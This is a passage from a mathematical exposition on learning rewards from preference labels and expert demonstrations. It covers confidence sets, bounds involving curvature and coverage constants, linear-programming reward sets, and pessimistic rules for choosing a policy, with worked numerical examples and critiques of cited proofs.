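and the average of the whole product is also 1. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average: if the average is 1, the quantity reaches k with probability at most 1/k. Taking k = |𝓡|/δ, a given candidate has Z_r ≥ |𝓡|/δ with probability at most δ/|𝓡|. The probability that this happens for at least one of the |𝓡| candidates is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is δ. This is the union bound. So with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate beats r* by more than log(|𝓡|/δ) in log-likelihood. That includes r̂, so the slack

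ζ = log( |𝓡| / δ )

keeps r* in the set. In the example with five candidates and δ = 0.05, this is log 100, or about 4.6.

The second step shows that a reward with nearly the highest likelihood must give nearly the right preference probabilities. Let

h²(r) = E[ Σ_o ( √P_r(o) − √P_r*(o) )² ],

where the average is over pairs from μ0 and μ1. This is a squared Hellinger distance, the same kind of distance that Foster and colleagues use for behaviour cloning. For a single labelled pair, the average of √(P_r(o)/P_r*(o)) is 1 − h²(r)/2, which is at most exp(−h²(r)/2). The average of √Z_r over N independent pairs is therefore at most exp(−N h²(r)/2). Applying Markov's inequality and the union bound to √Z_r and taking logarithms shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

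N h²(r) ≤ 2 log( |𝓡| / δ ) + L(r*) − L(r).

Every reward r in the confidence set has L(r) ≥ L(r̂) − ζ, and L(r̂) ≥ L(r*) because r̂ is the best fit in a class that contains r*. Therefore L(r*) − L(r) ≤ ζ, and h²(r) ≤ 3 log(|𝓡|/δ)/N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average squared error in the preference probability is at most h²(r).

The third step turns errors in probability into errors in reward. The reward difference is log(p/(1 − p)), whose slope is 1/(p(1 − p)). Let the curvature constant κ be the largest value of this slope over all the reward differences that 𝓡 allows. An error in p then causes an error at most κ times as large in the reward difference. Hence every r in 𝓡_ζ satisfies

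√( E[ ( (r(τ_1) − r(τ_0)) − (r*(τ_1) − r*(τ_0)) )² ] ) ≤ κ √( 3 log(|𝓡|/δ) / N ).

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, this bound holds and r* lies in the set, because each of these two events fails with probability at most δ.

The bound averages the error over labelled pairs, so the error can still be large for trajectories that μ0 and μ1 rarely produce. Zhan and colleagues likewise describe the likelihood set as approximating the set of all rewards whose average squared error on the labelled pairs is below a threshold. They also allow preference models other than Bradley–Terry, as long as a larger reward difference makes a preference more likely. For a smooth model of this kind, κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the curve that maps reward differences to probabilities.

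### How κ changes the numbers

For |𝓡| = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and N = 10,000, log(|𝓡|/δ) is about 9.9, and the root-mean-square error in the preference probability is at most √(3 × 9.9/10,000), or about 0.055.

To find κ, suppose the total reward of every trajectory lies between −B and B, so that reward differences lie between −2B and 2B. For a difference x,

1/(p(1 − p)) = e^x + e^(−x) + 2,

which is largest at x = 2B. For B = 1, κ is about 9.5 and the error in reward differences is at most about 0.52. The largest possible error is 4, which occurs when the true difference is 2 and the learner's is −2, so the labels have narrowed the uncertainty considerably. Increasing the number of candidates from a thousand to a million raises the bound only to about 0.68.

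For B = 3, κ is about 405 and the bound is about 22, although no error can exceed 12. It takes about 34,000 labels to bring the bound below 12, and about 18 million to bring it to 0.52.

Part of this increase comes from the proof. The third step uses the inverse sigmoid's steepest slope everywhere, though the slope falls quickly away from the extremes. If the true difference is 6 and the learner's preference probability is too low by 0.055, inverting the sigmoid exactly gives a difference of about 2.8, an error of 3.2 rather than 22. But large reward differences are still hard to tell apart, because they produce nearly the same distribution of labels.

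Rescaling the rewards does not help, because the Bradley–Terry model assigns a fixed preference probability to each reward difference. κ can be especially large for long tasks. If each of 20 steps earns a reward between 0 and 1, total rewards can differ by as much as 20, which makes κ about 485 million. A bound that includes κ as an unspecified constant may therefore be uninformative at any realistic sample size.

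### Infinite reward classes

A class of linear rewards is infinite, so its size has to be measured by something other than |𝓡|. Many of these rewards give almost identical preference probabilities, so it is enough to count groups of similar rewards, which Zhan and colleagues do with brackets. An ε-bracket is a pair of functions, a lower one that never exceeds an upper one, whose gaps on the two labels add up to at most ε for every pair of trajectories. A reward belongs to the bracket if its preference probabilities always lie between the two functions. The bracketing number 𝒩(ε) is the smallest number of ε-brackets that together contain every reward in the class.

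The first step of the proof then needs only a small change. Instead of comparing each reward with r*, one compares the upper function of each bracket with r*. The values of an upper function sum to at most 1 + ε over the two labels, so the average likelihood ratio is at most (1 + ε)^N. With ε = 1/N this is less than e, about 2.72, and

ζ = log( 𝒩(1/N) / δ ) + 1

is enough slack. The second step works in the same way with brackets of width 1/N².

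For linear rewards with d features, feature vectors of length at most 1 and weight vectors of length at most B, log 𝒩(ε) is at most of order d log(B/ε). Changing the weights by a vector of length ε changes a reward difference by at most 2ε and a preference probability by at most ε/2. A grid of weights with spacing of about ε therefore covers the whole class with roughly (B/ε)^d points. The narrower brackets in the second step only double the logarithm.

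Putting this into the bound gives an error of order κ√( (d log(BN) + log(1/δ)) / N ), which is how the reward error enters Jia's theorem for linear rewards. If we replace log |𝓡| with d log(BN) and set B = 1, δ = 0.05 and N = 10,000, the bound is about 1.6 with ten features. With a thousand features it is about 16, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 4. To keep the bound from growing, the number of labels must increase roughly in proportion to the number of features.

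### Choosing the slack

If ζ is too small, the set can exclude r*. Suppose A and B are equally good, so the true value in the five-candidate example is x = 0. With ζ = 0, the learner keeps only the best-fitting candidate. That candidate is 0.5 or −0.5 whenever one trajectory wins 57 or more of the 100 comparisons, so the learner discards the true value about 19% of the time. With ζ = 4.6, the learner discards it only when one trajectory wins at least 66 comparisons, which happens about 0.2% of the time. This is well below the permitted 5% because Markov's inequality and the union bound both overestimate the probability of failure.

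If ζ is too large, r* stays in the set along with many wrong rewards. The proof gives a bound for any slack:

error ≤ κ √( ( 2 log(|𝓡|/δ) + ζ ) / N ).

For B = 1 and the same numbers as before, raising the slack ζ from 9.9 to 100 doubles the bound from 0.52 to 1.04. If the slack grows in proportion to N, the bound does not shrink as N grows. A slack of N log 2 or more never excludes the zero reward, which predicts every label with probability 0.5 and so has a log-likelihood of −N log 2.

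Jia's paper gives three different orders for the slack. Let 𝒩 be the bracketing number. With N = 10,000 and log(𝒩/δ) = 9.9, and ignoring constants, they are:

| Where in Jia's paper | Order of ζ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem for a fixed dataset | √( log(𝒩/δ) / N ) | 0.031 |
| Proof of that theorem | log(𝒩/δ) / N | 0.00099 |
| Theorem for online learning | log(𝒩/δ) | 9.9 |

Jia defines the confidence set with a sum of log-likelihoods over the data, so only the last order is right. The factor of ½ in Jia's sum halves the required slack but does not change its order. The order in the proof would be right for an average over the data, since dividing the log-likelihood by N also divides the slack by N. The discrepancy arises in the proof of the uniform convergence lemma, where a factor of 1/N disappears from one line to the next. Jia also states this lemma for every reward in the class, but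 its last step holds only for rewards in the confidence set.

A learner that used 0.031 as the slack for the sum would have almost no protection against unlucky labels. In the example with A and B, changing a single label shifts the comparison between x = 0 and x = 0.5 by 0.5, sixteen times the slack. This matters because the proof of Jia's theorem bounds the gap under r* by the worst gap over the confidence set, which requires r* to be in that set. Jia justifies this step by realizability, but realizability only guarantees that r* is in the reward class.

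Using 0.031 as the slack for the average log-likelihood would be safe but loose. For B = 1, the error bound would be about 1.7 instead of 0.52, and it would shrink only like N^(−1/4), so halving it would take sixteen times as many labels. With a slack of order log(𝒩/δ) on the sum, the reward error has the rate κ√(log(𝒩/δ)/N) that Jia's theorem requires, so the mistake affects the recommended setting but not the final rate.

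### Adding the demonstrations to the likelihood

The set so far uses only preferences. One way to include the demonstrations is to add their log-likelihood to that of the labels, an approach associated with Li and colleagues (2024) and their paper *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning*. This requires a model of how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward. A common choice is that the expert picks better actions more often without always picking the best. In a one-step problem, for instance, it may write answer y with probability proportional to e^(r(y)). If π_r is the policy that such a model assigns to an expert with reward r, the joint score is

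L_joint(r) = Σ_pairs log P_r(o) + Σ_demonstrations Σ_h log π_r(a_h | s_h).

The proof carries over when both models are correct. The likelihood ratio of the combined data still averages 1, so the slack log(|𝓡|/δ) still keeps r* in the set. The second step gives

N h²_pref(r) + n h²_demo(r) ≤ 3 log( |𝓡| / δ )

for every reward in the set, where h²_demo is the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectories of π_r and those of the expert. The demonstrations therefore leave the guarantee for preference probabilities intact and add one for the expert's behaviour. Suppose the expert also chooses between A and B 100 times and picks A 80 times. Under this model with two options, each choice has the same likelihood as a preference label. The candidate x = 0 now falls short of the best fit by about 16, and only 0.5 and 1 remain.

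However, a wrong model of the expert can exclude the true reward from the confidence set. In the earlier example, the true rewards of answers A, B and C are 2, 1.5 and 0, but the expert writes B 80% of the time and C the rest because it does not know about A. Under the model, an expert with these rewards would write A more than half the time. An alternative reward that values A at −2 and agrees with r* on B and C fits the demonstrations better, by about 0.83 in log-likelihood per demonstration. After 20 demonstrations the difference is about 17, which is enough to exclude r* when the slack is 9.9. About 11 labels comparing A with B would offset this difference, but no number of labels can if μ0 and μ1 never produce A. The feasible reward set makes a weaker assumption, because it only requires the expert to be near-optimal and does not need a probability for each action.

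### A linear programme that needs no preference model

*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes both demonstrations and preferences with linear inequalities instead of likelihoods. The setting has finitely many states and actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and an infinite horizon with discount factor γ. The data cover the first H steps.

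For preferences, they keep every reward that satisfies

r(loser) − r(winner) ≤ ε_r for every labelled pair,

where r(τ) is the discounted total along the recorded trajectory. A positive ε_r lets a reward disagree with the labels by a limited amount, while a negative one requires each winner to be ahead by a margin. Kim and Zhang's group also treats labellers who report how strongly they prefer the winner. In that version the required margin grows with the reported strength.

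These conditions do not account for how often each trajectory wins. If A beats B 60 times and loses 40 times, they reduce to |r(A) − r(B)| ≤ ε_r, just as they would after 99 wins and one loss. Kim and colleagues introduce ε_r because contradictory labels can force the reward towards zero. However, if the labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model, no value of ε_r works well with plentiful data. When reward differences range from −2 to 2, even a difference of 2 produces the wrong label about 12% of the time. Once such an error appears in the data, r* satisfies the conditions only if ε_r is at least 2, and then the conditions exclude nothing. Kim and colleagues suggest lowering ε_r until the set becomes trivial or empty, but this does not guarantee that r* remains in the set.

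Their theorem for preferences concerns new labels. If r satisfies all N conditions, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that a new labelled pair violates its condition is at most

√( log(1/δ) / (2N) ).

For N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.2%. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality as if r were fixed before the data were seen, but the learner chooses r to fit the data. Suppose there are a billion possible answers, ε_r = −0.01, and each labelled pair contains two answers that appear in no other pair. Let r be 1 for every recorded winner, −1 for every recorded loser and 0 for every other answer. This r satisfies the conditions for all the labelled pairs, but it violates the condition for almost every new pair, because both answers are usually unseen and so have equal rewards.

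A union bound repairs the theorem for a finite class. A reward that violates new conditions with probability q satisfies all N recorded ones with probability at most e^(−qN), so with probability at least 1 − δ, every reward that satisfies them all has q ≤ log(|𝓡|/δ)/N. For a thousand candidates, this bound is about 0.1%. When each state-action pair has its own free reward parameter, standard learning theory gives a rate of order |S||A| log(N)/N, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The repaired theorem limits how often the reward disagrees with labels but not the errors in reward differences, so it can't replace the likelihood lemma in a bound on the gap. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their preference method lacks the kind of optimality guarantee that Zhan and colleagues prove.

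Its advantage appears when the labeller does not follow the assumed model. Kim and colleagues construct a one-step problem with three actions, where a_3 is best and a_1 is worst, and the labeller always ranks them correctly. The data contain many comparisons of a_1 with a_2, few of a_2 with a_3 and none of a_1 with a_3. The entries of the reward vector must sum to zero, and the vector can have length at most 1. They prove that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks a_2 above a_3 if the data compare a_1 with a_2 more than 2e³ (about 40) times as often as a_2 with a_3.

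With 990 comparisons of the common pair and 10 of the rare one, the fitted reward is about 0.67 higher for a_2 than for a_3, although a_3 wins all ten of their comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller who never errs implies infinitely large reward differences, but the length limit keeps them finite. The best fit uses most of the available length to separate a_1 from a_2 because most of the labels concern that pair. A slack of about 10 would still exclude every reward that ranks a_3 at least as high as a_2, since all such rewards fall short of the best fit by about 36 or more.

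Kim and colleagues show that the cautious method of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also picks a_2, while their own conditions with a negative ε_r give a_3. The example shows what can happen when realizability fails, but it assumes an error-free labeller. If one of the ten labels on the rare pair were wrong, no reward would satisfy the conditions with a negative ε_r.

### Combining the inequalities with those for demonstrations

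Kim and colleagues estimate the feasible reward set from demonstrations. They take the previous section's linear inequalities for a near-optimal expert, replace the true dynamics P and the expert's true state-action frequencies d_E with estimates, and apply the inequalities only to states and actions in the data. With the constraint matrix used in their experiments, they also add ε_x max_s |v(s)| to the left side of the inequality that limits the expert's shortfall from optimal to ε_g. This term allows for errors in the estimates.

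Their theorem compares the expert with rival policies that spend at most b times as much of their time on any state-action pair as the expert does. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the expert's normalised return under any reward in the set is within

ε_g + (1 + b)γ^H + (1 − γ^H) [ √( 2 log(1/δ) / n ) + b √( 2|S||A| log(2/δ) / n ) ]

of every such rival's. Kim and colleagues claim that a large enough b covers all policies, but this fails for policies that take actions the expert never takes. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and the expert always takes the first. With enough data, a reward of −1 for the first action meets the conditions. The method assigns a reward of 0 to the second because it does not appear in the data, and under the resulting reward the expert always makes the worse choice.

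The bound is also very loose at the paper's experimental settings (10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.95, H = 20, δ = 0.1 and b = 100). The term (1 + b)γ^H alone is about 36, while two normalised returns can differ by at most 2. Lowering this term to 0.1 would require trajectories of about 135 steps, and lowering the last term to 0.1 would require about 120 million demonstrations.

The learner keeps the rewards that satisfy both groups of inequalities. The demonstration conditions do not restrict the reward at state-action pairs the expert never visits, but the preferences can supply information there. A constant reward can satisfy both groups when ε_r is zero or positive and the trajectories have equal length, but requiring a margin between winners and losers excludes it.

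In the experiments, one action earned 1.0 and the other 0.9 in every state, and the expert chose the better action only 52% of the time. Kim and colleagues measured error as the distance between the state-action frequencies of the best policy under the learned reward and those of the truly best policy, averaged over 200 runs for each sample size. Their method generally had smaller errors than a likelihood method for demonstrations. Adding preferences reduced the errors further, and preferences with reported strengths helped more than simple choices between two trajectories. With preferences alone, their method improved faster with more data than the method of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao.

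The comparison on preferences alone used a labeller who never makes mistakes, so it shows robustness to one violation of the Bradley–Terry model but not which method is better when the model holds. For demonstrations alone, a third of the linear programme's trajectories came from a random policy, and the learner chose the reward in the set that separated the expert from that policy most clearly. Some of the success may therefore come from this choice rather than from the set itself. The measured errors are also not return gaps. Always choosing the worse action gives the largest possible error in this test but lowers the return by only 10%.

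## Choosing a policy against the worst plausible reward

Different rewards in the confidence set 𝓡_ζ can have different optimal policies, but the learner must return a single policy. If it knows the dynamics, it can compute the return J(π, r) of any policy π under any reward r in the set. It then needs a rule for choosing a policy based on these returns.

### Three rules for picking a policy

The best-fit rule uses only r̂, the reward with the highest likelihood:

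π̂ = argmax over π of J(π, r̂).

The reference rule comes from Zhan and colleagues. It scores each policy by its worst-case advantage over a fixed reference distribution μ_ref of trajectories, whose average reward is J(μ_ref, r):

π̂ = argmax over π of min over r in 𝓡_ζ of [ J(π, r) − J(μ_ref, r) ].

The expert rule, which Jia uses to train a student model from its teacher, minimises the worst-case gap to the expert:

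π̂ = argmin over π of max over r in 𝓡_ζ of [ J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) ].

Changing the sign of the last bracket turns the minimum of a maximum into the maximum of a minimum, so the expert rule is the reference rule with the expert's trajectories as the reference. This rule is also Syed and Schapire's game, restricted to rewards that fit the labels. If the slack is zero and r̂ is the only reward left in the set, both rules reduce to the best-fit rule, because the reference's return is then a constant that does not affect the choice of policy.

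A learner with n demonstrations τ_1, …, τ_n does not know J(π_E, r) exactly, so it uses their average reward instead:

Ĵ_E(r) = (1/n) Σ_i r(τ_i).

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, a, b and c, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The true weights are θ* = (1, 0.5), so the answers are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The expert chooses a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2, for an expected return of 0.9. In 50 demonstrations, a appears 37 times and b 13 times, frequencies of 0.74 and 0.26.

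Suppose also that the labels determine each weight to within ±0.4. The confidence set, centred on θ* to keep the numbers simple, then contains every θ with θ_1 between 0.6 and 1.4 and θ_2 between 0.1 and 0.9. If the learner copies the observed frequencies, its gap to the demonstrations is zero under every reward. Moving a share t of the probability from b to a changes the return by t(θ_1 − θ_2), which raises it by 0.5t under the true reward but lowers it by 0.3t under the weights (0.6, 0.9). Moving the same share from a to b could lower it by as much as 1.3t, and moving any probability to c lowers it under every reward in the set. The expert rule therefore copies the demonstrations, and its return is 0.74 + 0.13 = 0.87.

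If the labels determine each weight to within ±0.2, θ_1 is at least 0.8 and θ_2 is at most 0.7. Moving probability from b to a now increases the return under every plausible reward, so the learner always answers a and its return is 1.0, which is better than the expert's. The learner switches to this policy when the uncertainty in each weight falls below ±0.25.

The other rules give different results. For the reference rule, let μ_ref pick each of the three answers a third of the time:

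| Rule | Each weight known to ±0.4 | Each weight known to ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit | Always a (return 1.0) or always b (0.5), depending on r̂ | Always a (1.0) |
| Reference, with μ_ref uniform | a two-thirds of the time, b one-third (0.83) | Always a (1.0) |
| Expert, with 50 demonstrations | a 74%, b 26% (0.87) | Always a (1.0) |

At ±0.4, the learner with the uniform reference moves c's share to a, which gains at least 0.2 under every reward, but leaves b's share unchanged. The best-fit rule may get the best or worst result in the column.

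### How the best-fitting reward can mislead

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that in a bandit, a one-step decision problem, the best-fit rule can fail where a pessimistic rule succeeds. To see how, suppose the answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The reward class fixes B's reward at 0 and lets the other two lie anywhere between −2 and 2. Labellers compare A with B 1,000 times but C with B only once.

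In that single comparison, C wins with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. When it does, the likelihood keeps rising as r(C) increases, so the best fit sets r̂(C) to the limit of 2, while r̂(A) is close to 1. The best-fit rule then always answers C and loses 2 compared with A. Further comparisons of A with B leave the probability of this failure at about 27%.

The reference rule, with B as the reference, avoids the error. After one label, the log-likelihoods of r(C) = 2 and r(C) = −2 differ by 2, so any slack of 2 or more keeps both values in the set. The worst-case advantage of C over B is therefore −2. If A wins about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons, as the model predicts, every value of r(A) in the set is above about 0.56, even with a slack of 20. The learner therefore chooses A whichever way the single label turns out.

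In general, the best-fit policy's gap to a comparator π̄ is at most

[ J(π̄, r*) − J(π̄, r̂) ] + [ J(π̂, r̂) − J(π̂, r*) ].

The first bracket is the amount by which r̂ underrates the comparator, and the second is the amount by which it overrates the learned policy. The second is often large because the learner picks the policy that scores highest under r̂, which favors overrated policies. In the bandit, r̂ overrates C by 3.

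*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) analyses both the best-fit rule and the pessimistic rule for one-step problems. Its proof for the best-fit rule must bound the reward error on every answer that is optimal under some reward in the class, because the rule might select any of these answers. The pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty proportional to √(C(π) − 1) from each policy's estimated return, where C(π) is larger for policies that the data cover poorly. This penalty offsets the overestimate of the learned policy's return, so the loss depends on how well the data cover the best policy.

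### Why the score needs a reference

A learner could also be pessimistic without a reference, by maximising the smallest return J(π, r) over the set. Its choice could then depend on added constants, which no preference label reveals. Suppose the labels show that A is better than B by 1 but leave two candidate rewards:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Second candidate | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

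The smallest reward is 1 for A and 1.5 for C, so the learner chooses C. Subtracting 2 from every entry in the first row changes no preference probability, but it lowers C's smallest reward to −0.5, and the learner chooses A instead. With B as the reference, A's worst-case advantage is 1 and C's is −0.5 both before and after the subtraction, so the learner chooses A in both cases.

Zhan and colleagues recommend using one of the two sampling policies, μ0 or μ1, as the reference. Every labelled pair contains a trajectory from each, so the labels carry information about differences from the reference. This choice also guarantees that the learned policy is at least as good as the reference policy if r* is in the confidence set. The reference policy has a worst-case advantage of zero over itself, so the learner's choice must have at least zero, and its true advantage cannot be lower than its worst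 case. When the learner estimates the reference's return from the recorded trajectories, Zhan and colleagues allow an extra loss of order √(log(1/δ)/N).

The reference also determines what the learner does where the labels give no information. Suppose an expert always answers b, while the labels compare only a with c and show that a is better by 1. The learner answers a if the reference is c, but answers b if the reference is the expert, because b might be worth more than a. The better answer is a if b is worth 0.5 more than c, and b if it is worth 1.5 more.

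### Bounding the gap to any comparator

Suppose the learner uses the expert rule with Ĵ_E in place of the expert's true return, and that r* is in 𝓡_ζ, which the slack chosen earlier ensures with probability at least 1 − δ. Let π̄ be any policy in Π. Adding and subtracting Ĵ_E(r*) gives

J(π̄, r*) − J(π̂, r*) = [ Ĵ_E(r*) − J(π̂, r*) ] − [ Ĵ_E(r*) − J(π̄, r*) ].

Since r* is one of the rewards in the set, the first bracket is at most the maximum over r of Ĵ_E(r) − J(π̂, r). The learner chose π̂ to make this maximum as small as possible, so it is no larger than the same maximum for π̄. Therefore

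J(π̄, r*) − J(π̂, r*) ≤ max over r in 𝓡_ζ of [ Ĵ_E(r) − J(π̄, r) ] − [ Ĵ_E(r*) − J(π̄, r*) ].

Both Ĵ_E and J are linear in the reward, so the terms combine into

J(π̄, r*) − J(π̂, r*) ≤ max over r in 𝓡_ζ of [ Ĵ_E(r − r*) − J(π̄, r − r*) ].

The right-hand side measures how much the average reward error, r − r*, differs between the demonstrations and the comparator's trajectories. It does not contain π̂, so the bound needs no information about how reward errors affect the learned policy. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) uses the same argument for any rule that maximises a lower bound on the return. The loss is then at most the amount by which the lower bound underestimates the comparator's return.

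If the optimiser only gets within ε_opt of the smallest possible maximum, the gap grows by at most ε_opt. The rule does not depend on the comparator, so the same learned policy satisfies the inequality for every π̄ in Π.

Putting J(μ_ref, ·) in place of Ĵ_E gives the corresponding bound for the reference rule. Zhan and colleagues prove that, with slack of order log(𝒩(1/N)/δ), the learned policy satisfies

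J(π̄, r*) − J(π̂, r*) ≤ c κ C √( log(𝒩(1/N)/δ) / N )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here c is an unspecified constant, κ is the curvature constant, 𝒩 is the bracketing number, and C is the coverage coefficient for comparing π̄ with μ_ref. The comparator can be any policy, including one that uses the whole history. For linear rewards, this recovers the guarantee of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao up to logarithmic factors.

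### The expert gap is a product of two errors

If Π contains the expert, we can take π̄ = π_E. The bound becomes

expert gap ≤ max over r in 𝓡_ζ of [ Ĵ_E(r − r*) − J(π_E, r − r*) ],

which is the largest sampling error that the demonstrations make when they estimate the expert's average of r − r*. For linear rewards, with μ̂_E for the average features of the demonstrations and μ(π_E) for the expert's feature expectation, this is at most

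max over θ of Σ_i |θ_i − θ*_i| · |μ̂_E,i − μ_i(π_E)|.

Each term is a weight error multiplied by a frequency error. In the example, the demonstrations show a in 74% of cases instead of 80%, and b in 26% instead of 20%, so each frequency is off by 0.06. With weights known to ±0.4, the bound is 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.048, and the true expert gap is 0.9 − 0.87 = 0.03. With weights known to ±0.2, the bound is 0.024 and the true gap is −0.1. The bound is never negative, because setting r = r* makes the bracket zero, so it cannot show that the learner has beaten the expert.

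The bound is zero if either the reward or the expert is known exactly, however poor the other kind of data is. When the preference data varies every feature often enough, each error shrinks like one over the square root of its own sample size, so the expert gap shrinks like 1/√(nN). The general formula from the start, which adds demonstration error to reward uncertainty, gives a looser bound.

If the absolute values of each candidate reward's weights sum to at most B, the absolute errors in the weights sum to at most 2B. Even when the preference labels are useless, the bound is therefore at most twice the one for matching features without preferences.

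The figures 0.048 and 0.024 use the true weights and frequencies, which the learner does not know. To compute a bound from the data, it must allow for θ and θ* being at opposite corners of the set, which doubles the possible weight error to 0.8 at ±0.4. With 50 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that each frequency error is at most 0.21. The resulting bound is about 0.33 at ±0.4 and 0.17 at ±0.2. With 5,000 demonstrations, these figures fall to about 0.033 and 0.017.

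A similar result holds for rewards that are not linear. Suppose the reward class is finite, the demonstrations are independent of the labels, and for every r in the set, r − r* varies by at most W across the trajectories that the expert can produce. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound then give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expert gap ≤ W √( log(|𝓡|/δ) / (2n) ).

A reward error that is the same on all of these trajectories does not increase the performance gap. However, W may stay large if the labelled pairs differ greatly from the expert's behaviour.

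When Π does not contain the expert, as can happen when a small student learns from a large teacher, we can take π̄ to be the policy in Π closest to the expert. The expert gap is then at most J(π_E, r*) − J(π̄, r*) plus the bound for π̄.

### The optimality gap and Jia's theorem

Now take π̄ = π*, the best policy in Π, and suppose the learner knows the expert's behaviour exactly, so that Ĵ_E(r) = J(π_E, r). The bound becomes

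optimality gap ≤ max over r in 𝓡_ζ of [ J(π_E, r − r*) − J(π*, r − r*) ].

What matters is therefore how wrongly a plausible reward can judge the difference between the expert and the best policy. The coverage coefficient C relates this error to the root-mean-square error on the labelled pairs, which the confidence set limits to order κ√(log(𝒩(1/N)/δ)/N). Multiplying the two gives Jia's theorem for a fixed dataset. With probability at least 1 − δ,

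J(π*, r*) − J(π̂, r*) ≤ O( κ C √( log(𝒩(1/N)/δ) / N ) ).

For linear rewards with d features and weight vectors of length at most B, the theorem gives

J(π*, r*) − J(π̂, r*) ≤ O( (1 + e^(2B)) · ‖φ(π_E) − φ(π*)‖_(Σ⁻¹) · √( (d log(BN) + log(1/δ)) / N ) ).

Here φ(π) is the feature expectation of π. The matrix Σ measures how much the features differ within labelled pairs, with a small multiple of the identity added. The norm is large when the expert and the best policy differ in features that rarely vary within a pair. Jia summarises the theorem as requiring on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² labelled pairs for a loss of ε, up to logarithmic factors. That summary omits κ, C and d, which can matter more than ε.

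In the example, the expert's answer frequencies are known exactly. The expert answers a with frequency 0.8 and gives the other answer with frequency 0.2, while the best policy always answers a. When the reward weights are known to ±0.4, the bound is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16. The learner copies the expert and has a true optimality gap of 0.1. When the weights are known to ±0.2, the bound is 0.08 and the true gap is zero.

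The numerator in Jia's definition of C averages r* − r, but the derivation requires r − r*. Suppose the expert always answers b and the best policy always answers a. The true reward is 1 for a and 0 for b, and the only other candidate swaps these values. As long as both candidates fit the labels, the expert rule selects b and earns 1 less than the best policy, but the coefficient is negative for the swapped reward. Taking the absolute value of the numerator fixes this. The linear version is unaffected because it uses a norm, and Zhan and colleagues' definition has the right sign.

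The theorem also omits the sampling error of the demonstrations. It treats the teacher's policy as an input, although Jia's experiments include GPT-4 as a teacher whose outputs are the only thing available. With n demonstrations, the bound needs a second term:

optimality gap ≤ max over r of [ J(π_E, r − r*) − J(π*, r − r*) ] + max over r of [ Ĵ_E(r − r*) − J(π_E, r − r*) ].

The second term bounds the expert gap. With 50 demonstrations and weights known to ±0.4, the full bound is 0.16 + 0.048 = 0.208, and the true optimality gap is 0.13. The correction is small here, but without it the bound can fail when demonstrations are scarce. A single demonstration has a 20% chance of showing answer b. If it does, the learner with weights known to ±0.4 always answers b and loses 0.5, more than three times the bound for an exactly known expert. The corrected bound is 0.8.

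### Which loss to guard against

Lazzati and Metelli place robust choices of this kind in a general framework. The user specifies a set of possible outputs and a loss L(r, x), which is what output x would cost if r were the true reward. The learner then picks

x = argmin over x of max over feasible r of L(r, x).

The framework uses the worst case instead of an average because the feedback determines which rewards are possible without assigning probabilities to them. It covers several tasks, and the choice of loss can change the policy even when the set of rewards is the same.

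The imitation loss is the absolute difference |J(π_E, r) − J(π, r)|, which penalises a policy for beating the expert. In the example with weights known to ±0.2, the return from always answering *a* could differ from that of the demonstrations by up to 0.26 × 0.9, or about 0.23, while copying them gives a difference of zero. The imitation loss therefore selects copying, with a return of 0.87. The expert rule drops the absolute value and obtains a return of 1.0.

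For planning, the loss of a policy π under a reward r is max over π' of J(π', r) − J(π, r), the optimality gap π would have if r were true. Suppose the learner answers a with probability p and b otherwise, with weights known to ±0.4. The loss is at most 1.3(1 − p) if a is the better answer and at most 0.3p if b is better. The worst-case loss is smallest where these bounds are equal, at p ≈ 0.81, where it is about 0.24 and the true return is 0.91. Copying the demonstrations has a worst-case optimality gap of 0.34. Planning lowers this by 0.10, but its return could fall 0.02 short of the demonstrations. It also uses the demonstrations only if they helped to narrow the set of rewards.

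Lazzati and Metelli find that when the output is itself a reward function, the robust choice is a kind of centre of the feasible set, and that this centre may lie outside the set. Similarly, a robust policy may not be optimal for any plausible reward.

### Pessimism about policies or about values

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) distinguishes two ways to be pessimistic. Policy-centric pessimism chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return across plausible environments. Value-centric pessimism finds the plausible environment in which the best achievable return is lowest and uses an optimal policy for it. The two methods take the maximum over policies and the minimum over environments in opposite orders.

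In one of their examples, there are two actions and two plausible environments, with these rewards (taking their small parameter Δ to be 0.01):

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| First environment | 1 | 0 |
| Second environment | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The best achievable reward is 1 in the first environment and 0.51 in the second, so value-centric pessimism uses the second and picks y. If the first environment is the real one, y falls 1 short of the best achievable reward. Policy-centric pessimism picks x, whose worst reward is 0.49 and which falls at most 0.02 short.

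This comparison assumes that the learner must commit to one action. If it can randomise, under policy-centric pessimism it picks each action half the time, because that earns 0.5 in both environments, which is more than 0.49. It then loses 0.5 in the first environment. Worst-case return is a poor objective here because it gives too much weight to an environment in which every action earns little. The planning loss compares each action with the best one in the same environment. A learner that minimises this loss picks x about 98% of the time and loses at most 0.02.

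A second example adds an action z that earns 0.99 in both environments. Action x earns 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and y earns 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Action z is not optimal in either environment, but it loses only 0.01 relative to the best action in each. A learner that picks one plausible reward and optimises it will choose x or y, and may lose 1.

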